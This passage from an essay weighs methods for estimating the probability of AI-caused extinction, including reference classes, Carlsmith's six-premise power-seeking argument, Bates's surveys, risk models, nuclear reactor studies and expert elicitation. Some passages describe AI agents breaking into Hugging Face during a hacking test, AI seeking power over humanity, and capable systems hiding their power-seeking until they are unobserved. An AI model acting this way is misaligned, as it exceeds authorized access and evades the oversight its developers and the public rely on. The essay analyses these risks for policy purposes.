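The 5% depends heavily on the prior. Before anyone has invented anything, *n* is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance that the first threatening invention will kill everyone. Nine survivals then bring this down to 5%. Another common prior, which counts one imaginary extinction and one survival, would give 9%. Someone who started with a probability of one in a million would still be at about that figure after nine survivals. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the prior has a large effect and expects his result to be too high.

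The survivals do rule out some very high risks. If each of the nine kinds of invention had carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 13% chance of surviving them all. Freitas-Groff calculates that the chance of nine survivals falls to one in a hundred only when the risk is about 40% each time. The record is therefore consistent with both a sceptic's view that the risk is negligible and a worried researcher's estimate of 10%.

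Freitas-Groff raises a further difficulty, mainly for natural hazards such as asteroids. Anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity survived, whether the danger was small or our ancestors were lucky. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a driver's years without an accident, because an insurer can also see the drivers who crashed.

### Extending the record of smaller disasters

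There have been plenty of accidents and attacks that killed many people, so a forecaster can plot how often they happen at each size and extend the line to eight billion deaths. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, catastrophes that kill 10% of a population happen about once in five centuries, and their frequency is inversely proportional to the death rate. Applying this rule to all of humanity and extending it to a death rate of 100% would predict an extinction about every 5,000 years, but our species has survived for around 300,000 years.

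The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extrapolates from a better record, a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a clear trend from the smallest attacks to the largest, which killed about a thousand times as many people. Extinction would kill about ten million times as many people as the largest attacks. If the trend held that far beyond the data, the chance that terrorists would wipe out humanity in the next fifty years would be 3 in a billion. If the trend bent slightly downward, the chance could be a thousand times smaller, and titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously.

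Freitas-Groff includes a similar calculation for biological terrorism, from different data, and gets about 0.056% over fifty years. That is nearly 200,000 times as high as titotal's figure for terrorism of every kind. At least one of these numbers must be badly wrong, because extinction from biological terrorism cannot be more likely than extinction from all terrorism. (Asteroid impacts are easier to extrapolate, because physics connects the small ones to the large ones.)

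Deaths caused by AI systems would be the most direct record to extrapolate from, but Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and none of the curves he tried fitted the data. As titotal notes, even a curve that fitted well would describe today's AI, while people who fear extinction are worried about a later kind of AI.

### Whether several weak classes add up to a good estimate

Freitas-Groff knows that critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one it prefers. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the range of answers can still show what is reasonable. He concludes that the risk is large enough to justify concern without a Pascal-style argument, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of extinction above 50%.

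There is no reason to expect the errors in Freitas-Groff's reference classes to cancel out when the classes are combined. Car recalls, mammoth extinction and bioterrorism are all imperfect substitutes for AI extinction, and nobody knows whether each one makes the estimate too high or too low. Combining measurements often helps when they all measure the same thing. Ten cheap thermometers, for example, can together give a good reading of a room's temperature because their errors partly cancel out.

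Combining Freitas-Groff's estimates settles little, because the result depends heavily on the type of average. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are, so the largest ones dominate it. A geometric mean averages their orders of magnitude, which gives the small ones more influence. For 1% and 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. For all of his fifty-year extinction estimates, Freitas-Groff gets an arithmetic mean of about 4% and a geometric mean of about 0.03%, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

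The whole range is still far above the one-in-ten-million ceiling that Price borrowed from aviation, so a minister who accepted that ceiling might feel able to act without choosing a reference class. But some of the individual calculations give zero, and the lower end of 1 in 10,000 depends on how Freitas-Groff weighted and combined them.

The exercise is more useful for questioning particular forecasts. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, while Freitas-Groff's ten-year average for the animal class is under 2%. Hubinger would need to explain why AI is more dangerous than that class suggests, perhaps because AI would be more like humans than like an average ape. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion would need to explain why AI is safer than almost everything on Freitas-Groff's list.

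### The two central questions

Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these classes shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are right about the first question. Freitas-Groff mostly estimates what would happen in the fifty years after a superhuman AI appeared, which assumes that one will appear. His list of inventions cannot show whether one will, because it contains only things that people succeeded in inventing. A better class would be technologies that experts predicted, including those nobody managed to build.

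Narayanan and Kapoor go slightly too far on loss of control, because the animal class does at least involve a more capable newcomer taking over from those already there. But humans design and test AI and decide when to release it, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. Freitas-Groff grants that this could make his estimates too high. If anything, he leans towards thinking they are too low, because the danger may depend on an AI's absolute intelligence as well as its lead over us, especially if it can improve itself.

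He also estimates that a superhuman AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources. This outcome covers much more than extinction, and could be good if the AI managed the resources well. He bases part of the estimate on the share of assets that governments and companies hold, but people run those organisations, so their wealth is weak evidence of whether people could control a machine.

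### Hickman's nuclear comparison

Hickman's main example of a risk worth forecasting without a clear reference class is nuclear escalation. She cites James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, who had only one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several close calls as evidence. He compared the task to forecasting the 2024 US presidential election from the results of the four elections before 1804, when the electoral system changed.

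Acton still thought it worth trying to estimate the risk of nuclear war, partly because forecasters have to ask what would change it. For example, they have to ask how much more likely nuclear war would become if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea, or how likely further escalation would be if Russia used one nuclear weapon. The answers can help even if the overall estimate is wrong. An official who learns that an action would triple the risk has a reason to avoid it, whether the risk started at 0.1% or at 1%.

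Hickman also points to the invasion of Ukraine itself. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but predicting the invasion was much easier than predicting AI extinction. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, its troops were visibly gathering at the border, and the forecasters could update their estimates every day.

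Nuclear escalation is a closer parallel to AI extinction, but nobody has shown that forecasts of it are accurate. Nuclear weapons also already exist, whereas someone forecasting extinction from superintelligent AI must first guess whether anyone will build it. Hickman's comparison is a good argument for asking forecasters what would raise or lower the risk from AI, but it does not help an official choose between a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 6.

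## Estimates from theory and risk models

Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise is that nobody has a tested theory for calculating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they name one existential risk, asteroid impact, for which scientists have something close to such a theory.

### How scientists estimate the risk from asteroids

Small asteroids explode in the atmosphere often enough for scientists to count them. Brown and colleagues (2002), in *The flux of small near-Earth objects colliding with the Earth*, studied about 300 explosions that US satellites had recorded over eight and a half years. They found that impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy rises. If *N* is the number of impacts per year that release at least *E* kilotons of energy, then approximately

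*N* = 3.7 ÷ *E*^0.9.

The formula gives an impact of 5 kilotons or more nearly once a year, and one of 10 megatons or more about every 1,100 years. The explosion that flattened a Siberian forest near the Tunguska river in 1908 was probably about 10 megatons.

An asteroid 1 kilometre wide would release roughly 75,000 megatons, and the formula, extrapolated from much smaller impacts, gives one such impact every 3.3 million years. Astronomers can instead count asteroids of this size through telescopes and calculate from their orbits how often they would hit Earth. This method gives about one impact every 600,000 years, more than five times as often as the formula predicts.

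Scientists also use data from nuclear weapons tests, and some assumptions about physics, to estimate how much energy an impact would need to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Chapman and Morrison (1994), in *Impacts on the Earth by asteroids and comets*, put the threshold for such a global catastrophe at an asteroid about 2 kilometres wide, and the chance of an impact that large at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

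This step relies most on judgement. The threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 kilometres, and asteroids at the lower end hit Earth roughly a hundred times as often as those at the upper end. The catastrophe Chapman and Morrison describe would kill a large share of humanity but fall well short of extinction, and nobody can test how many people would survive something worse.

Sky surveys have since lowered the estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hits Earth in an average century at 1 in 6,000. By then, astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids, and none was on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% remained a threat, so Ord's figure for the next century is 5% of 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 120,000.

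### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The probability for a single asteroid can change much faster. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but no threat to humanity as a whole. NASA's estimated chance of impact passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. It fell to 0.28% two days later and to 0.004% by 24 February.

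The geometry explains the rise and sudden fall. The first observations fitted many slightly different orbits, which would put the asteroid at different points along a line near Earth on the day of the possible impact. If the line is 1 million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and it crosses the full width of Earth, about 12,700 kilometres, then the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. The next observations may show that Earth is off the line, and the chance then drops almost to zero.

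Throughout those two months, astronomers put new measurements into the same equations, without changing their theory or their opinions. The European Space Agency's own calculation peaked at 2.8%, close to NASA's. Nobody has an equation that turns an observation about AI into a new probability of extinction.

### Biological anchors

One well-known attempt at a theory of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), compares computers with brains. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used several "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation a developer would need to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

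The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second. A 32-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds, so growing up and learning a profession takes about 10^24 calculations. Google used more than that in 2022 to train PaLM, a language model that could not do most human jobs, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra's highest anchor assumes a developer would have to match all the computation evolution did to produce the human brain, about 10^41 calculations. She gave each anchor a weight, projected how fast computing would get cheaper and budgets would grow, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

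The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the date depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions in such work far weaker than those behind asteroid estimates. They also point out that the work doesn't address loss of control. This is the more serious gap, because Cotra's calculation would give the same date whether the resulting AI obeyed people or tried to overthrow them.

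### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to cover the remaining steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems they have lost control of. He counts this as an existential catastrophe, though it need not involve extinction.

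He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He then gives a probability to each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
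| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

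Carlsmith's estimate is the final product, about 5%, and he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, but he did not specify in his note which factors had changed.

Carlsmith supports each factor with arguments, not measurements. He gives the third premise only 40% partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. He gives the fourth 65% because some developers will be less careful than others, and their rivals will feel pressure to keep up. For the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and still very far from the defeat of humanity. A reader could accept all his reasoning and still choose 25% or 60% for any of these premises.

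Small changes like that compound. If every factor rises by ten percentage points (with the last one stopping at 100%), the product is 12.7%, and if every factor falls by ten points, it is 1.6%. Two people who differ by twenty points on each premise can differ by a factor of eight on the result. If the factors move by twenty points in each direction, the product ranges from 0.4% to 26%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave about 1% and 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he happens to be thinking about.

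Carlsmith also warns that the method itself may make the estimate too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a ten-step argument at most a 35% chance, however strong each step is. Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent.

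### Bates's distributions

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that using a single value for each premise hides how uncertain people are. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate probabilities for six steps similar to Carlsmith's, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions had no 2070 deadline and assumed that someone would invent AGI, so his results should be higher than Carlsmith's even if everyone agreed about the danger.

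Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied six answers, one picked at random from the respondents for each step. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates presents as his best estimate.

A smaller example shows where the drop comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step half of the experts say 10% and half say 90%. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, and the geometric mean of all four is 9%. But their ordinary average is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers for the two steps (50% × 50%).

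Bates is right that most of the results can be low even when the average is not, so research that revealed whether the risk is low or high could be very valuable. But this does not show that the overall probability is 1.6%. Someone who may face a 1% risk or an 81% risk, and can't tell which, should use the ordinary average to calculate expected deaths. In Bates's own simulations, that average stays close to the Future Fund's estimate of 15%. As with Freitas-Groff's reference classes, the answer depends heavily on the choice of average.

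Bates also admits that the method fails if the steps are related. In the two-step example, the experts who say 90% for the first step might also say 90% for the second, because both answers depend on whether AI systems will be good at deceiving people. The only possible results are then 1% and 81%, and the ordinary average rises from 25% to 41%. His distributions also describe the opinions of only 42 people, and if people who follow AI risk tend to be too worried or not worried enough, all 5,000 simulations will reflect that error.

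### What splitting the question achieves

Splitting a disaster into steps can produce a real theory. The US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into equipment failures and operator mistakes. Parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to keep records, so the study could base many of the individual probabilities on data. Carlsmith's six steps have no such records, so the probability of each is a judgement, and so is their product. Nobody can check any of these judgements against outcomes before the catastrophe happens or fails to happen.

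Carlsmith calls his estimates subjective and unstable and asks readers to treat them as tentative. He gives them because a phrase such as "significant risk" would convey less of what he thinks and make productive disagreement harder. He also argues that people who care about the future bet on it through their actions, even if they never state a forecast.

Bates's survey supports the first of these reasons. The self-described experts' answers multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. The two groups gave similar answers to most of the questions, but the experts put the chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, against 57% for everyone. Replacing the experts' 76% with 57% would close more than half of the gap between the totals. Anyone trying to settle the disagreement could see from the separate answers, but not from the totals, that they should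 start with whether people could contain such a system.

Carlsmith's product is still a subjective estimate, but readers can see what went into it and replace the parts that seem wrong. That makes it better than a bare number like Hubinger's. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, however, because a sceptic has no more reason to accept the 40% for the third premise than to accept the product. The list of premises might also be wrong or incomplete, a problem that affects scientific risk estimates too.

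### The missing baseline

A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that AI, unlike climate change, has no baseline. Scientists can describe a world without climate policy fairly clearly because a power company has no commercial reason to cut its emissions unless someone rewards or forces it to. AI companies would try to control their products even without policy, so the reader concluded that probabilities are useless for existential risk from AI.

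That conclusion is too strong. An official choosing between two policies needs to compare the risk under each, and doesn't need to imagine a world with no precautions. Climate scientists project warming under several emissions paths. Forecasters could similarly estimate the risk from AI both if governments pass no new laws and if they require independent tests before each release.

The objection does work against Carlsmith's 5%, because his factors already include guesses about how people will respond. He thinks the trillion-dollar premise might be false partly because earlier accidents would lead companies and governments to take precautions. A minister can't tell from the 5% how high the risk would be without those precautions, and Carlsmith says he is not assessing ways to reduce the risk.

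### Risk models for cyberattacks

Newer models do have a baseline, though for a narrower kind of harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, first estimate how much damage attackers would do without AI and then how much AI would add.

For cyberattacks, the method multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose 100 criminals each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of criminals and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $60 million a year. The $40 million increase is the model's estimate of the annual damage due to AI.

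*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI systems scored higher on two hacking tests. For the others, the researchers used language models in place of experts. Where they could compare the two, the language models often predicted much smaller increases than the experts did in quantities such as the number of attackers.

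In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree, and Carlsmith published his for a similar reason.

These models draw on more data than Carlsmith's estimate, because criminals attack computer systems every day and victims report some of their losses. However, the models estimate annual damage in dollars, not the probability of extinction. SaferAI's researchers want to extend the method to loss of control, but so far they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks.

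*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains why the extension will be difficult. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts and deals mainly with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Most of these models also assume that their factors are independent, which is rarely realistic. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling these links is laborious because the number of possible pairs rises from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

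Loss of control is even harder to model, because it has no historical cases and no shared list of steps like the one for hackers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that researchers cannot practically recreate real-world conditions to test each step of a scenario. Even the baseline for cyberattacks is becoming harder to measure, because fewer attacks happen without AI as more attackers use it.

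Jackson and colleagues think imperfect models can still be useful. Two models might disagree about the total damage but agree on which of three safeguards would prevent the most, and an official could act on that agreement. Setting a limit on acceptable risk is harder, because a regulator who wants assurance of safety needs an upper bound. Each model covers only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so the total risk estimate is likely to be too low.

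### The Hugging Face breach

Carlsmith predicted that AI systems might break out of their test environments or gain unauthorized access before they became capable of a catastrophe, and he called such incidents warning shots. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models.

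The breach supports some of Carlsmith's premises much more than others. It shows that developers already want agents that can plan and hack. It also supports the third premise, because a leading company failed to stop its agents from attacking an outside organisation. But the agents were in a hacking test, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary work. Breaking into one company also falls far short of seeking lasting power over people. The attack caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and it offers little evidence on whether a more capable system could defeat a determined human response.

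It is also unclear how much the breach should change the product. Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's factors and raises the third premise from 40% to 60% because of what the agents did, which raises the product to 7.7%. If she also expects frightened companies and governments to become more careful, she might lower the fourth premise from 65% to 45%, which brings the product down to 5.3%. Astronomers could calculate how each observation of 2024 YR4 changed the chance of impact, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't determine how large either of these changes should be.

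A quantitative theory would need to relate incidents like this one to much larger ones, as astronomers relate small impacts to large ones. A single breach can't show how quickly such incidents become rarer as they become more serious. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes a new institute that Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman founded to bring mathematicians into AI safety. The institute hopes, among other things, to give the field a better theoretical foundation.

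A longer record of incidents might not be enough, because AI systems can respond to being watched. Carlsmith points out that a more capable system would be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice and stop. Warning shots could therefore become rarer because developers had fixed the problem or because the systems had learned to wait for a better opportunity, and years without incidents would be consistent with either explanation.

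## Whether actuarial and scientific risk estimates also rest on judgement

Carlsmith's factors are judgements, but engineers and climate scientists also use judgement to estimate the risk of rare disasters, and governments rely on their results. A defender of AI extinction probabilities can therefore ask why officials should treat Carlsmith's number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see the difference as one of degree, and accept in their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that even an insurer chooses a reference class by intuition. The contrast they draw between the two kinds of estimate depends on how much of an accepted estimate is judgement, and on whether anyone can find out when that judgement is wrong.

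### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1975, US power companies had run water-cooled reactors for a combined total of about 200 years without a core meltdown. That record was too short to show how rare meltdowns are, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) instead used smaller failures to calculate the chance of a meltdown.

The researchers used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree begins with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path would melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The researchers added up the probabilities of the important paths and got a 1 in 20,000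 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. They thought the true figure might be five times higher or lower.

The measured inputs included failure records for pumps and valves, the national census, and weather data from reactor sites. The researchers had to judge which paths to include, how parts would perform in the extreme conditions of an accident, and how often a single cause would disable several parts at once.

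Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, defended the use of subjective probabilities. They thought experienced people's opinions could be accurate, and gave the example of betting odds, which match horse race results remarkably well over the long run. They also pointed out that the engineers had supplied subjective probabilities only for some of the steps in a meltdown, mostly ones they knew from experience, and not for a meltdown as a whole. They advised extra caution where there was no experience, as with a rupture of the steel vessel around the core.

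Lewis and colleagues were much harsher about how the researchers had handled failures with a common cause. One calculation concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. A single rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If rods fail independently, three neighbouring rods would all fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, the figure is 1 in a million. The researchers took the geometric mean of the two figures, 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The arithmetic mean would have been about 1 in 2 million, 500 times as high.

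They could also compare the study's treatment of shutdown failures with experience. In 659 reactor-years of operation in the US and abroad, a test at one reactor in Germany had found a shutdown system that did not work. If operators test such a system every month, a fault will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system is broken when they need it is then

(1 ÷ 659) × (2 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.00006,

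which is four to five times the study's estimate.

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the overall probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Norman Rasmussen, the study's director, agreed. A later review, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and that its error ranges were much too narrow.

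The NRC then announced that it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable, according to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. About two months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that the 1975 researchers had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these dangers too little attention.

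The accident was also some evidence about the total. If the rate is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in 659 reactor-years is only about 3%. At five times that rate, it is about 15%. One accident is too little evidence to tell which rate is right, but each further year of operation adds more.

This history supports both sides. The researchers' judgements helped them find the right dangers, and the NRC would have done well to act sooner. But the NRC also did roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do with AI extinction probabilities when it stopped relying on a total that its reviewers could not defend. Lewis and colleagues similarly recommended that the NRC use the method widely to compare accidents and set research priorities, but generally avoid calculating absolute probabilities without adequate data.

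### Ice sheets and Cooke's method

Judgement plays a larger part in forecasts of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea levels. Computer models of ice sheets have severe limitations, so Bamber, Oppenheimer, Kopp and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked glaciologists for their own estimates. They combined the answers using a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, a co-author, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

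Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) describe the test in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. The 22 glaciologists answered 16 questions from their own field, and the organisers could look up the true answers. For each quantity, an expert gave a low, middle and high value. She was meant to choose them so that she thought the truth had a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

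Two invented experts show how the scoring works:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expert A, out of 16 | Expert B, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| Between the low and middle values | 45% | 7 | 4 |
| Between the middle and high values | 45% | 7 | 4 |
| Above the high value | 5% | 1 | 4 |

Expert A's results are about as close to the expected shares as 16 questions allow. Expert B is overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The accuracy score, about 0.99 for A and 0.001 for B, is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

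An expert could protect her accuracy score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke's method also scores how informative the ranges are. Her weight is the product of the two scores. Informativeness varies much less between experts than accuracy does, so A would count for far more than B even if B's ranges were somewhat narrower. Kurowicka and colleagues say this weighting generally performs better than treating all experts equally. It can also reveal famous scientists who are poor judges of their own uncertainty.

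The glaciologists then used the same three values to estimate future snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea, for 2°C and 5°C of warming. From these estimates, Bamber and colleagues calculated at least a 5% chance that the sea will rise by more than 2 metres by 2100 if emissions stay high. Two metres is more than twice the upper value the UN's climate panel published in 2013.

Glaciologists can measure the ice melting today, but they have to judge how the ice sheets will respond to much warmer conditions. A test can expose an overconfident expert before anyone uses her estimates. The glaciologists also made projections for 2050 as well as 2100, so measurements of the ice could reveal a serious error 50 years before the later date.

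The highest projections are the hardest to check. They depend partly on processes such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs, which GlobalMass' *Plain language summary* describes as poorly understood. An expert who did well on questions about known glaciology could still be wrong about these processes. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* compared other expert estimates of Antarctic ice loss with observations and a model. The estimates fitted well, and adding the observations only moved the 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 from 0.14–0.55 metres to 0.15–0.55 metres. But the probability of more extreme losses depended considerably on how the researchers turned the experts' answers into a probability curve.

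Some climate researchers make a complaint much like Narayanan and Kapoor's. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that experts are difficult to calibrate on events nobody has observed. It also reports an argument by Le Cozannet and colleagues that expert knowledge of future sea level fits too many probability curves to single one out.

### Test questions for AI extinction

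A good test question for Cooke's method has an answer that the organisers know and the experts don't, and it requires the same knowledge as the question the organisers want answered. Such questions exist for some parts of AI. The organisers could ask how much computation a company used to train a model, or how often a model tried to cheat in an unpublished experiment. The answers would show which experts understand current systems and know the limits of their own knowledge.

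Test questions would not show who can judge whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves. The glaciologists were also tested on known facts and then asked about unknown ones, but ice in 2100 will obey the same physics as ice today. Nobody knows which facts about current AI will still hold for a superhuman system, so nobody can base test questions on those facts.

Another difference is that Cooke's method scores experts' ranges for quantities such as millimetres of sea-level rise, whereas human extinction either happens or doesn't. Organisers could split the extinction question into measurable steps and weight the experts separately on each. This might improve estimates of when developers will build systems that can plan and hack, but it would help much less with Carlsmith's later premises about the defeat of humanity.

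Testing experts on questions about current AI could still be useful. If an expert is badly overconfident on these, officials have a reason to discount her estimate of extinction, which is a harder question. A high score would be a much weaker reason to believe her estimate.

### Insurance with few past claims

Car insurers can rely on plentiful past claims, but insurers also cover risks with much thinner records, such as cyberattacks. Ordinary cyberattacks produce claims every year, so an insurer can measure their cost and correct its prices. But it has to judge how likely it is that one attack on widely used software will hit thousands of clients at once, because years of ordinary claims could give no sign of that risk.

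Insurers limit how much they depend on this judgement. An insurer that covers 10,000 companies for up to $1 million each cannot owe them more than $10 billion, however wrong its estimate of a mass attack. Insurers can also exclude the worst cases. Lloyd's of London has warned that cyber losses could greatly exceed what the insurance market can absorb, and Narayanan and Kapoor note in AI as Normal Technology that Lloyd's does not cover severe state-backed attacks.

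Some insurers are now doing the same with AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions apply to ordinary lawsuits, such as claims that a chatbot damaged someone's reputation, and don't imply that insurers expect a catastrophe. An insurer may exclude a risk because it thinks the risk is high or because it cannot set a price it trusts.

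This could give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because businesses that estimate risks for a living often avoid relying on a guess about the worst case. But a government cannot avoid the risk of extinction by excluding it from a contract. When an insurer withdraws, somebody else carries the risk. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the federal government would pay part of any very large loss. Congress had no reliable probability of another attack, but it did have a recent example of the harm, and sharing the cost of insurance restricts people much less than banning a technology.

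### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation from well-tested physics depends partly on judgement. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when a scientist calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the figure is the chance of disaster given that her argument is sound. The theory might be false, the model poor or the arithmetic wrong.

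If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert all ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. Physicists used the effects of natural cosmic rays to calculate that the chance of such a disaster was below 2 in a billion per year.

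Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. Now suppose that, if the argument was wrong, the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 per year. The formula gives

(0.000000002 × 0.997) + (0.001 × 0.003) ≈ 0.000003,

or 3 in a million, which is 1,500 times the physicists' figure. If the chance of disaster given a faulty argument was only one in a billion, the total would stay at about 2 in a billion. The result depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can calculate.

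The argument did contain an error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that no one would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The corrected argument was even more reassuring, but the error shows that experts can overlook a mistake in an important safety argument.

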